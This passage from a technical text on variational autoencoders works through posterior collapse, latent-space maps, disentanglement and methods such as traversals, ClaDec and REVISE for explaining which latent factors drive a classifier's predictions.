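Suppose the data contain only two images, equally common. With their average subtracted, their lists of pixel values are $a$ and $-a$. The VAE has one latent variable. Its encoder maps $a$ to a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and $-a$ to one with mean $-m$ and the same variance.

A latent point $z$ could have come from either image. Under squared error, the best output at $z$ is the average of the two images, weighted by how probable each one is there. The two Gaussian densities at $z$ have the ratio $e^{2mz/s^2}$, which gives

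$$f^*(z) = a\,\frac{e^{mz/s^2} - e^{-mz/s^2}}{e^{mz/s^2} + e^{-mz/s^2}} = a\tanh\left(\frac{z}{\ell}\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{s^2}{m}$$

The output is $-a$ when $z$ is far below zero, $a$ when $z$ is far above zero, and the average of the two images at $z = 0$. The length $\ell$ sets the width of the transition between them.

Stretching the whole axis does not change the reconstruction if the decoder compensates, so the KL term alone sets the scale. With $k = m^2/s^2$, the KL term is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1+k)s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2]$. This is smallest at $s^2 = 1/(1+k)$, so $m^2 + s^2 = 1$.

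For $k = 4$, this gives $s^2 = 0.2$, $m \approx 0.894$ and $\ell \approx 0.224$. At the centre of the right-hand class, the output is $a\tanh 4 = 0.9993a$, almost the original image. At $z = 0.224$, it is $0.76a$.

The value of $k$ depends on the balance between reconstruction and the KL term. Divided by β, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) = R\,g(k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+k), \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{2\beta\sigma_x^2}$$

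where $a^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $a$ and $\sigma_x^2$ is the assumed pixel variance. The function $g(k)$ is the share of the squared error that remains. It is 1 when the two clouds coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. For small $k$, $g(k) \approx 1 - k$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+k) \approx k/2$, so

$$\mathcal{L}(k) \approx R - \left(R - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k$$

If $R$ is below ½, even a small separation raises the loss, and the best encoding gives both images the same cloud. The threshold $R = \tfrac{1}{2}$ is the same as $a^2 = \beta\sigma_x^2$.

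The model is much simpler than a real VAE. Each class is a single image, so all sevens are identical, and each class has one Gaussian, whereas a real encoder gives every image its own. The model also assumes that the decoder is optimal for squared error and that training reaches the lowest loss. The threshold changes if each pixel is instead modeled as black or white with some probability, as in many VAEs for digits.

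### How a small feature disappears

Suppose two kinds of image differ only in a faint mark, which changes 10 pixels by 0.4. Each kind is 0.2 from the average in those pixels, so $a^2 = 10 \times 0.04 = 0.4$. Another two kinds differ in overall brightness, by 0.2 in all 784 pixels. Each is 0.1 from the average, so $a^2 = 784 \times 0.01 = 7.84$. With $\beta = \sigma_x^2 = 1$, $R$ is 0.2 for the mark and 3.92 for the brightness. The VAE encodes the brightness but not the mark, although the mark changes its pixels by twice as much. At $\beta = 8$, $R$ for the brightness falls to 0.49, so the VAE no longer encodes the brightness either.

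A classifier might depend on the mark completely. The unsupervised VAE would drop it all the same, so every decoded image would show the mark at its average strength, and moving around the latent space would never reveal that the prediction depends on it. (For the same reason, a search that generates failures from the latent space cannot produce a fault that the VAE does not encode.)

A VAE can also lose a feature while keeping the classes separate. In an extension of the model, each class varies along one continuous factor with variance $w^2$, and Kalinin finds that this factor alone collapses when $w^2 < \beta\sigma_x^2$. Clean, separate clusters on a map are therefore not evidence that the VAE has kept the variation within them.

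Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for complete collapse, which occurs when $\beta\sigma_x^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. For the two images above, it is $a^2$, so the two thresholds agree. They treat the data as Gaussian and check whether small departures from the collapsed state would improve the loss.

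Li and colleagues used the threshold to predict collapse at $\sigma_x^2 \approx 23.78$ for CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8-by-8 grey images, and at $\beta \approx 22.15$ for a convolutional VAE on Fashion-MNIST. In the trained networks, the KL term fell to zero near both values. One can compute the threshold before training, but it marks the point at which the last latent variable stops carrying information. The variables seemed to collapse at different settings, so a VAE far below the threshold may already have lost many weaker features.

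### Rare kinds of input

A rare kind of input must differ more to get its own domain, because it contributes little to the average loss. Kalinin calculates two thresholds for a class that makes up a given share of the data. The thresholds below are in terms of $R$, and $2a$ is again the difference between the two images.

| Share of the data | A separate domain has the lower loss above | The merged state is unstable above |
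|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 3% | 1.49 | 4.30 |
| 1% | 1.87 | 12.6 |

Between the two thresholds, separating the rare class would lower the loss, but small steps toward separation raise it at first, so training that starts from the merged state can get stuck there. This range is wide for a class that makes up 1% of the data, so of two VAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, one could separate the class while the other does not. The calculation does not give the odds of this, since real training is noisy and may escape the merged state.

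A rare class that does separate ends up far from the origin, because the average of all the encoded data has to be zero. With shares of 80% and 20%, the centre of the smaller class is four times as far from the origin as the centre of the larger one. The rare class's domain is also narrow, so a class with 5% of the data gets about 0.9% of the prior's probability at $R = 10$ and 0.2% at $R = 1{,}000$. Among 1,000 random draws decoded from the prior, an average of about nine would belong to that class at $R = 10$ and two at $R = 1{,}000$, instead of 50.

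Rare inputs that resemble a blend of two common kinds can end up in the wall between their domains. Kalinin used circles and squares as the common images and a rounded square as the rare one. The decoder produces shapes between a circle and a square in the wall anyway, so at some frequencies of the rounded square, the VAE placed it there and it had no domain of its own. An elongated rhombus, which looks less like a blend, merged into the circles or formed an island.

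The outcome depended on how the loss compared images. At one setting, rounded squares, which made up 0.1% of the data, formed an island when the loss compared images pixel by pixel but were part of the wall when it compared blurred images. Anyone who discards the walls as meaningless transitions would also discard such a class.

### Distances

Distance in a latent space is a poor measure of how different two inputs are. In the two-class model, raising $R$ from 10 to 100 makes the squared difference between the images ten times as large, but the optimal $k$ rises only from about 7 to about 12. The distance between the class centres grows from 5.3 to 6.9 cloud widths. In latent units it grows only from 1.87 to 1.92, because $m$ cannot exceed 1.

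The same step can also have very different effects in different places. The function $a\tanh(z/\ell)$ is steepest at $z = 0$, where, for $k = 4$, the output changes about 750 times as fast as at the class centres. A short step across the wall replaces one kind of image with another, while an equally long step inside a domain changes almost nothing.

Frenzel, Teleaga and Ushio (2019) point out in *Latent Space Cartography* that a thin class boundary in the latent space may correspond to a vast empty region of data space. They add that the Gaussian prior packs data densely near the origin, so a segment there is likely to cover more variety than an equally long segment near the edge.

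Frenzel and colleagues' remedy is to lay a grid over the latent space, estimate how much the decoded output changes within each cell, and stretch the map so that equal areas stand for equal amounts of change, much as a cartogram draws countries in proportion to their population. The same method can use the class probabilities from a classifier trained on the latent variables instead of the decoded output. The stretching then shows where the predicted class changes quickly. The method discards the direction of change, and for images it requires choosing how to measure meaningful differences. Frenzel and colleagues doubt that pixel distance is a good measure.

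### Gaps, and four quantities that look alike on a map

An empty area on a latent map could be one where few inputs land, the classes are hard to tell apart, or the decoder produces poor outputs. People colour these maps by four different quantities, which Kalinin distinguishes. The values below are for the two-class model with $k = 4$.

| Quantity | Midpoint, $z = 0$ | Class centre, $z = 0.894$ |
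|---|---|---|
| Density of the encoded data | 0.121 | 0.446 |
| Density under the prior | 0.399 | 0.267 |
| Probability of the likelier class | 0.5 | 0.9997 |
| A separate classifier's confidence on the decoded image | Depends on the classifier | Depends on the classifier |

The prior is densest at the midpoint, where data are scarce. If the wall is the region where neither class has a probability above 0.9, it runs from −0.246 to 0.246 and contains about 19% of random draws from the prior but only 7% of the encoded data. Such blends are therefore more common in samples from the prior than they would be among the classifier's inputs in use.

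A point in the latent space is class-ambiguous when encodings of both classes overlap there. Classifier confidence is computed on the decoded image. It can be low inside a domain because the image is blurred, and high in a wall, for example if a classifier labels a blend of a 4 and a 9 as a 9 with confidence 0.95. None of the four quantities is the classifier's error rate.

A scatter plot of encoded means also complicates interpretation because it leaves out the width of each cloud. Kalinin encountered this problem when testing the wall law on networks trained with 8-by-8 images of the digits 0 and 1, using two latent variables, four values of β from 2 to 16 and three random seeds. The two-class model predicts that the wall widens as β rises, but the measured width shrank.

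The measurement used Gaussians fitted to the encoded means alone. As a VAE approaches collapse, the means get closer together while each cloud stays broad. With $m = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 0.99$, the two classes overlap almost completely, but a plot of their means still shows two separate dots. The experiment confirmed that the classes move closer together as β rises, but not the predicted wall width. The digits also vary within each class, and the model doesn't include that variation.

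Some gaps come from the shape of a factor, such as the circle of rotation angles, and not from missing inputs. When Kalinin trained two-variable VAEs on rotated digits, the encodings of the 0, the 1 and the 8 each formed a ring. The centre of a ring decodes to an average over all orientations, so the hole is not an undiscovered class. Turning one of these digits by 180° moved its encoding by only 0.17 to 0.67, while turning it by 90° moved it by 2.7 to 2.8. This makes sense for digits that look much the same upside down. But in a VAE trained on four digits, the encoding of the 3 also went round its ring twice for each full turn of the digit, although a 3 has no such symmetry. The ring's shape is therefore not a reliable guide to the object's symmetry.

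*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer et al., 2021) proposes a check that needs no labels. It decodes a latent point and encodes the result again. If the new point is far from the original, the encoder does not invert the decoder there, which indicates a hole in the latent space.

The same procedure can test single axes. One replaces the value on one axis with a new random draw, decodes and re-encodes the points from before and after the change, and compares the results. A score of 1 means that the encoder fully recovers the change, and a score near 0 means that the axis has no detectable effect, often because of posterior collapse. If changing either of two axes also moves the other, the two probably represent one factor together, as the two axes of a rotation ring do.

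### Why an axis need not be a factor

Nothing in a VAE's prior makes its axes match the factors that produced the data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a rotation. A standard two-dimensional Gaussian is round, so rotating it by 45° leaves it unchanged. If the decoder undoes the rotation before producing an image, the model generates the same images with the same probabilities. But each new axis is an equal mixture of the two old ones, so if the old axes were slant and thickness, moving along a new one changes both.

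Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem arises for any prior with at least two independent continuous variables, not only for Gaussians. The latent space can be remapped in infinitely many ways that leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A method that uses only the inputs cannot distinguish the original factors from the remapped ones, so axes that match one set must mix the other.

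The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it doesn't show that disentanglement never happens. Locatello and colleagues themselves note that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally learn the true factors. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

For the 2018 paper, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets. They scored how well the axes matched the known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed. They could not find the good models without labels, because neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term reliably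 predicted the scores. When the settings that did best on one data set were used on another, with the same measure of disentanglement, they matched or beat a random choice only about 59% of the time.

They also found that stronger regularisation generally made the axes less correlated in random draws from the encoded clouds but more correlated in the means. Maps usually show the means, and the classifying layer of Bhushan and colleagues also takes them as input, so a penalty on the draws may still leave the axes that people use dependent on each other.

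An ordinary VAE does have preferred axes, for a different reason. Its encoder outputs one width per axis, so it can narrow a cloud along an axis but not along a diagonal. In the two-class model, Kalinin finds that turning the wall by 45° raises the loss by 0.28 at $R = 10$. The axes therefore tend to line up with the directions in which the decoded image changes most, but an axis that lines up this way may still mix several factors. In Kalinin's example with three classes that all vary along the same continuous factor, the layout with the lowest loss, of those tested, put the class and the factor on one axis.

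### Information that can pin the axes down

One response to the impossibility result is to keep using single unlabelled inputs but restrict the model or the factors. For example, Locatello and colleagues note that independent, non-Gaussian factors can be recovered if they combine linearly, but in general not if they combine nonlinearly. Other responses add information, such as the factor values for even a few inputs. Training can use these values directly, an approach that *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) classes as semi-supervised. It only works for labelled factors, which limits its use for discovering unexpected ones.

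Another kind of information is an auxiliary variable, something recorded alongside each input, such as its class or the time. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that such a variable can make the underlying factors recoverable. They trained a classifier to distinguish real pairs of input and auxiliary variable from pairs with a random auxiliary variable. Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to VAEs by giving the latent variables a separate prior for each value of the auxiliary variable, with the axes independent within each prior.

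Suppose, for example, that the two latent variables have variances 1 and 1 in one class, and 4 and 1 in the other. After a 45° turn, the first class looks the same, but in the second class the new variables have a covariance of 1.5. They are no longer independent, so the turned axes don't fit the model. If the classes differed only in their means, the turn would just move the means, and the turned axes would fit as well as the original ones. This is why CLAP requires the label to change the variances.

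Weak supervision uses looser information, such as which inputs belong together. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a framework for working out when partial labels, matched pairs or ranked pairs guarantee disentanglement. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) needs only pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby video frames, without labels for which factors they share.

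The method encodes both images as distributions and calculates the KL divergence between them on each axis. An axis counts as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.1, the midpoint is 1.6 and the first three axes are shared. Training then replaces the two distributions on each shared axis with their average, so the axis can encode only one value for the pair.

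The theorem assumes unlimited data, a smooth and invertible process that generates the images, and a known, fixed number of changed factors. Each factor must also have some chance of being the only one that stays unchanged within both of two different pairs. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may not meet these conditions, but across more than 15,000 trained models on five data sets, the method reliably learned disentangled axes, and the researchers could choose good models without labels. For medical images, a natural source of pairs would be scans of one patient on two different machines, which would keep the anatomy the same and change the scanner, but might also change the patient's position.

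### What different objectives keep

The classifier in a joint model also adds information, but it changes what the latent space contains. Kalinin compares the VAE with deep kernel learning (DKL), which trains a network to place inputs in a latent space from which a Gaussian process can predict a number. A Gaussian process estimates the value at one point mainly from the values at nearby points. Unlike a VAE, DKL has no decoder and no Gaussian prior on the latent space. A hybrid model combines the VAE and DKL objectives.

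All three used the MNIST digits. One target was ink density, the average pixel brightness, and the other was a fixed number assigned to each digit class.

The VAE kept stroke shape and thickness as well as digit identity. DKL trained on ink density arranged the images almost in a single line and put different digits with the same amount of ink next to each other. DKL trained on the class numbers formed tight groups and discarded much of the variation within each digit. In the hybrid, a small weight on predicting ink density left the digits fairly well organised. A large weight made ink density vary more smoothly across the map, but it made neighbouring points less likely to be the same digit and worsened the reconstructions. These results come from five seeds.

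Distances also mean something different in DKL. In the VAE, the distance between two classes weakly reflects how different they look. In Kalinin's analysis of DKL, that distance is roughly proportional to the difference between the classes' target values over a middle range, and classes with nearly equal targets merge.

For the hybrid, Kalinin derives that a factor that helps the prediction can survive in the encoded means even when it is too weak for the decoder to show. In the earlier nearly collapsed case, with $m = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 0.99$, the means are at ±0.1, and a predictor that uses only the means can separate the classes perfectly with a large weight. The decoder averages over two clouds that almost coincide, so at $z = 0.1$ it outputs about $0.01a$, or 1% of the true difference. Someone looking at decoded images would see no change while the prediction flipped. A predictor that uses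 random draws from the clouds would not have the same advantage. Kalinin's derivation is for a Gaussian process that predicts a number, so for a classifier this risk is plausible but not established.

### Two-dimensional pictures

Most latent spaces have more than two dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot can hide a clear separation between classes. Suppose the two classes with $k = 4$ differ along one of 16 latent axes, while the other 15 carry no information and follow the prior. A plot of any two of those 15 shows a single round blob. Along a direction at 60° to the informative axis, the class centres are at ±0.447 and the width of each class is 0.894. A cut at the midpoint puts 31% of the points on the wrong side, compared with 2.3% along the informative axis.

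A linear projection of the latent space can also put a point on the boundary between domains and a point in the middle of a domain at the same spot, so an average colour there describes neither. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE, which try to keep close neighbours together, often show clusters that a linear projection misses, but the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them are not reliable.

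Training a VAE with just two latent variables removes the need for a projection, but everything then has to fit into two dimensions. Kalinin tested this with synthetic data that had three independent factors. In the idealised model, a strong enough third factor is preserved because one axis folds back and forth into strands, one for each level of that factor. The trained networks did not reliably learn this solution. They organised two of the factors and mostly suppressed the third or mixed it weakly with the others. If the classifier depended on that third factor, the map would be easy to read but would show hardly any trace of it.

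## Finding the latent factors behind a prediction

Latent traversal is the most direct way to find out what the classifier responds to. It means changing one latent variable at a time, decoding the result and checking whether the classifier's output changes. A map of the latent space shows where the VAE places each input, but not which latent variables affect the classifier's output.

### From an axis to a named factor

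A traversal starts by encoding an image and taking the mean on each latent axis. It then steps the value on one axis through a range, often −3 to 3, and keeps the other axes fixed. The decoder turns each latent point into an image, and the classifier gives each image a probability. A person looks at the row of images and names what changed.

The table shows invented results for a classifier that tells 4s from 9s. The starting image is a 9, and the classifier gives it a 0.94 probability of being a 9. It gives the VAE's reconstruction of the image a probability of 0.91.

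| Axis, as a person might name it | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke thickness | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Slant | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Closure of the top | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The right baseline for these numbers is 0.91, because the VAE alone caused the drop from 0.94. A person might conclude that the classifier relies mostly on whether the top of the digit is closed, partly on stroke thickness, and not on slant.

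One image isn't enough for that conclusion, because the range for thickness might average 0.40 over a thousand 9s but only 0.03 over a thousand 4s. The range also depends on how far the axis is moved. Only about 5% of the prior lies beyond ±2, and between −1 and 1 the thickness axis changes the probability by 0.22 instead of 0.46. Moving one axis at a time also misses the effects of combinations. If the label changes only when the stroke is thin and the top is open, moving either axis alone may have no effect.

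Naming the axis is the least reliable step. An axis can mix several factors, so the images with thin strokes might also have a small gap at the top. A person would then call the axis "thickness" even though the classifier was responding to the gap. To check, one could measure both features in the decoded images, or thin the strokes of real images with image-processing software and see whether the classifier's output changes about as much as it does along the axis.

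### Three meanings of "relies on"

Saying that a classifier relies on stroke thickness could mean that thickness correlates with the output, that changing thickness changes the output, or that the classifier represents thickness internally. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose people draw 9s with thicker strokes than 4s, but the classifier depends only on whether the top is closed. Thickness then correlates with the classifier's output, but thickening a 4 doesn't change that output. A factor can also affect the output without correlating with it. If thickening makes "9" more likely for upright digits and less likely for slanted ones, the two effects can cancel out and leave no overall correlation.

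A hidden layer may contain enough information to work out stroke thickness even if the later layers don't use it. Thickness can also change the output of a classifier that doesn't represent thickness, for example if thin strokes break up and the classifier responds to the breaks.

A traversal tests the effect of a change but doesn't show how the classifier computes its answer. The methods below differ in which of the three meanings they test, and their papers don't always distinguish the three.

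### Ranking factors by mutual information

With a hundred latent variables, nobody wants to look at a hundred rows of images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoder*, rank the axes by the mutual information between the input and each latent variable $z_h$:

$$I(x; z_h) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z_h|x)\,\|\,q(z_h)\right)\right]$$

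Here $q(z_h)$ is the distribution of that variable pooled over all inputs. An axis in posterior collapse scores zero.

The pooled distribution has no simple formula, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian centred at zero, with the variance $\sigma_*^2$ that fits best. That variance is the average of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ over the inputs, and putting it into the formula for the KL divergence leaves

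$$I_{\text{est}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_*}{\sigma(x)}\right]$$

The score therefore compares the spread of the whole data set on an axis with the width of a single input's cloud. If $\sigma_* = 1$ and each cloud has a width of 0.1, the score is 2.3 nats.

The estimate is too high when the pooled distribution isn't Gaussian. In the two-class model of the previous section, with $k = 4$, the pooled variance is 1 and each cloud has variance 0.2, so the estimate is 0.80 nats. But learning which of two equally common images one has provides at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information. An axis that separates two clusters can therefore get too high a score.

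On handwritten digits, the top 10% of the latent variables carried practically all the estimated information (24.3 nats). Reconstructions from those variables alone had a squared error of 5.6, the same as reconstructions from all of them. The error was 15.0 with the top 5% and 71.7 with none. The variance of each latent variable, an older criterion, did not identify the important ones.

This ranking doesn't involve the classifier. On photographs of faces, the high-scoring factors included background colour, smile and the angle of the face. Background colour would score just as high even if the classifier were a smile detector that ignored it. The score is still useful for discarding latent variables, because a variable can't carry more information about the label than about the input, so one that scores zero can't help to predict any label.

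Liu and colleagues also tried this on brain-wave recordings of people watching videos, with four classes of emotion to predict. A predictor that used the top half of the factors was right 52% of the time, compared with 53% when it used all of them. With the top 10%, it was right 46% of the time, although those factors carried 38.3 of the 53.8 nats. The test set had only about 128 videos, so the drop from 53% to 46% is about nine videos.

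One could instead compute the mutual information between each latent variable and either the label or the classifier's output. That would rank factors by relevance to the task, but on recorded data it would still measure only correlation, so thickness would score well in the example where people draw thicker 9s.

### Training a factor to change the output

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues don't rank the axes of a finished VAE. They train one in which a few chosen axes have as much effect on the classifier as possible. If $z_c$ stands for these causal factors, $z_r$ for the remaining latent variables and $g$ for the decoder, training solves

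$$\max_g\; I(z_c; Y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{D}\left(p(g(z_c, z_r)),\, p(X)\right)$$

$Y$ is the class according to the classifier's probabilities, not the true label. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the decoded images match the distribution of the data. The VAE version uses the evidence lower bound as $\mathcal{D}$.

To illustrate the first term, suppose a causal factor has two equally common values. If the classifier's probability of an 8 is 0.9 at one value and 0.1 at the other, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 nats.

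Mutual information normally measures correlation, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give this objective a causal interpretation by starting from a different quantity, information flow. Information flow uses the distribution of $Y$ after someone sets $z_c$ to a value, while mutual information uses the distribution of $Y$ in cases where $z_c$ happens to have that value. In their model, the two distributions are the same because the latent factors are independent and nothing else influences them. They state explicitly that the causal interpretation depends on these assumptions.

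I would be a mistake to read "causal" as a claim about handwriting or lungs.

The effect is measured on decoded images, so if the decoder thickens the strokes whenever it closes the top of a digit, the causal factor includes both changes, and nothing in the objective separates them. The objective also rewards any change that alters the classifier's output, even one too slight for a person to see, and only the second term limits this.

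The weight $\lambda$ therefore affects which directions the causal factors take. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds only when two conditions hold together. When $\lambda$ is small, both causal factors point in nearly the same direction, the one that changes the output most. When $\lambda$ is larger, they point in two separate directions, which represent the data better.

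To choose the settings, they first train with no causal factors and add latent variables until the fit stops improving. They then convert the variables into causal factors one at a time, raising $\lambda$ after each conversion until the fit recovers. They stop when another causal factor adds no influence.

For a classifier of 3s and 8s, this gave one causal factor and seven others. Varying the causal factor turned 3s into 8s and changed the prediction, while varying the others changed features such as skew and thickness but not the prediction. A saliency map, which marks influential pixels, can't make this distinction when the loop and the stroke thickness affect the same pixels.

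The second classifier sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, and the VAE had two causal factors and four others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one factor at a time with a random draw from the prior and measured the classifier's accuracy on the decoded pictures. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a causal factor and hardly at all when they replaced one of the others. This confirms that training worked as intended, but the objective had already selected the causal factors for their effect on this classifier. A harder test would be to plant a known dependence in a classifier and check whether people could name it from the images.

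### Decoding the classifier's own activations

To learn what the classifier represents internally, which none of the above shows, one can train a decoder on the activations of a hidden layer (the numbers the layer produces for each input).

In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) present ClaDec, which trains a plain decoder, not a VAE, to reconstruct the input from one layer of the unchanged classifier. Detail that the layer has discarded should be missing from the reconstruction. But a decoder blurs images anyway, so they also train an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture and treat only differences between the two reconstructions as evidence about the classifier.

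For pictures of handbags, the ordinary autoencoder kept the shades of grey, while ClaDec lost them and produced more uniform, typical handbags. For one misclassified picture of a sandal, ClaDec's reconstruction from a later layer lost the holes and looked like a sneaker, but the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction still looked like a sandal.

Schneider and Vlachos can also make the reconstructions depend more strongly on the classifier, by training the decoder with the loss

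$$\alpha \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{class}}(\hat{x}, y)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's loss on it. At $\alpha = 1$ the decoder aims only for a familiar-looking picture. At $\alpha = 0$ it aims only for a picture that the classifier assigns to the right class. To measure how faithful the pictures are to the classifier, they train a new classifier on the reconstructions and test its accuracy. These are the results for the last convolutional layer on Fashion-MNIST:

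| $\alpha$ | Reconstruction error | Accuracy of the new classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285.5 | 90.3 |
| 0.001 | 25.4 | 90.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.35 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 7.49 | 88.2 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the pictures are black and white patterns that no person could recognise. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the reconstruction error is only 11% above its minimum and most of the gain in accuracy remains, so the trade-off between recognisable pictures and accuracy is mild over much of the range.

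The accuracy test is a weak measure of faithfulness, though, because a decoder that stamped a small mark for the predicted class in the corner of each picture would also do well on it. The test shows that information about the class reached the picture, but not that the classifier uses the visible features.

Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, go further by changing the classifier's internal representation. They fit a VAE to the activations of the last hidden layer, with latent variables that can only be 0 or 1. Flipping this binary code and decoding it gives new activations. The classifier's final layer turns these into a new prediction, and a separately trained generator turns them into a picture.

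They applied this to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". Flipping the code changed the "smiling" prediction for 98.9% of images, the "attractive" prediction for 97.1% and the "big lips" prediction for 92.1%, so the intervention strongly affects the classifier's last step. However, these rates aren't broken down by bit, so they don't link any single bit to a concept. For "big lips", encoding and decoding the activations also lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.3%, so some of the information the classifier used was lost even without flipping the code.

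When the prediction changed from attractive to unattractive, the face in the picture became older. Changing the "big lips" prediction changed the skin colour, and changing the "smiling" prediction changed the apparent gender. Gat and colleagues also trained two smile classifiers, one on data in which most smiling faces were women and one on data in which most were men. The pictures for "smiling" looked feminine with the first classifier and masculine with the second.

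But the generator could produce this result even if the classifier looked only at the mouth. The generator has to draw a whole face from activations that contain little besides the smile, so it fills in the rest with features that usually go with a smile in the data. In CelebA, most women smile and most men don't, so the picture would look feminine whether or not the classifier used gender.

Changing the input itself avoids this problem. Gat and colleagues used StyleCLIP, which edits photographs according to a text prompt. Changing the gender of a face moved the smile score from 0.05 to 0.58 in one photograph and from 0.82 to 0.03 in another. Changing the skin colour moved the "big lips" score from 0.26 to 0.68. This is better evidence that the factors affect the output, but it comes from a handful of photographs, and editing gender may also alter the mouth.

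### Searching for a counterfactual

A traversal moves along one axis, which may not be the shortest way to a different prediction. A counterfactual search moves along all axes at once. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced a method called REVISE, which solves

$$\min_z\; \ell\left(f(G(z)),\, y'\right) + \lambda\, c\left(x,\, G(z)\right)$$

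$G$ is the decoder, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the desired class and $c$ a distance between the original input $x$ and the changed input. The search starts at the encoding of $x$ and takes small steps along the gradient until the predicted class changes. Like the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, it needs the classifier's gradient.

Joshi and colleagues designed REVISE to tell people how to get a better decision. In one example, a linear classifier predicts that a credit client will default. A method for linear classifiers suggested raising the client's latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing their marital status. REVISE suggested smaller changes to more attributes, including reducing the months overdue from 12 to about 1. Its suggestions changed a median of nine attributes, compared with two for the other method.

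That may not be better advice, since nobody can undo eleven overdue months. A decoder can also still produce impossible combinations. For a neural network, REVISE produced a client whose largest bill in six months (1,549) was smaller than their latest bill (2,060).

REVISE can also reveal a bias. Joshi and colleagues trained two hair-colour classifiers on CelebA, one of them on data in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. They then searched for counterfactuals with the other hair colour and had a separate classifier judge the gender. Gender changed in 43% of cases for the biased classifier and 17% for the other. (An appendix swaps the descriptions of the two training sets, which would reverse the result, but the main text and its example images agree on this version.)

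The 17% matters as much as the 43%. In the other classifier's training data, too, most blond people were female, so it may have used gender to some extent. The VAE learned from the same faces, so moving towards blond hair in its latent space probably also moves towards female faces, whatever the classifier does. A single counterfactual that changes both hair and gender can't show whether the classifier or the VAE caused the gender change. Comparing two classifiers through the same VAE is more informative, because the VAE's contribution should be similar for both.

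### Why the search stops at unrealistic images

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, found that REVISE can fail even on handwritten digits. When they used it to turn a 5 into a 1, it produced a symbol that didn't look like any digit, although the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.99 of being a 1. Averaging over 50 classifiers barely helped.

Their explanation starts from the empty space between classes. The classifier has no training images from that space, so its boundary can lie almost anywhere there, and training makes the boundary steep. A VAE compresses the same space into a thin layer, the wall described in the previous section. In the latent space, the unrealistic images are therefore very close to the realistic ones, and the classifier's probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 among the unrealistic images. The gradient leads the search into the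 wall, and the search stops there because it has reached its target.

In the two-class model with $k = 4$, the decoder's output is $a\tanh(z/0.224)$, and the search starts at the centre of the left-hand class, $z = -0.894$. Suppose the image classifier is so steep that it gives the right-hand class a probability of 0.99 once the output reaches $0.23a$. The search then stops at $z = 0.05$, where the output is a blend of about 61% of the right-hand image and 39% of the left-hand one. A classifier fitted to the latent points instead gives the right-hand class the probability $1/(1 + e^{-8.94z})$, which reaches 0.99 only at $z = 0.51$, where the output is $0.98a$, or 99% the right-hand image.

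*Clarity* uses the same remedy. Theobald and colleagues train an ensemble of classifiers directly on the latent variables and search with their average gradient. These classifiers' probabilities rose smoothly along straight lines between two encoded digits, while the image classifiers' probabilities jumped and sometimes had several peaks. The search is also up to ten times faster because it doesn't pass through the decoder at every step.

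The method lowered accuracy on the digits from about 99% to 96%, which means about four times as many errors. It also can't explain an existing classifier, because it replaces the classifier. The evidence that it gives better counterfactuals is mostly a set of example images. On CelebA the two methods gave similar results, though REVISE sometimes changed the person's gender or added makeup. Theobald and colleagues call the CelebA results preliminary.

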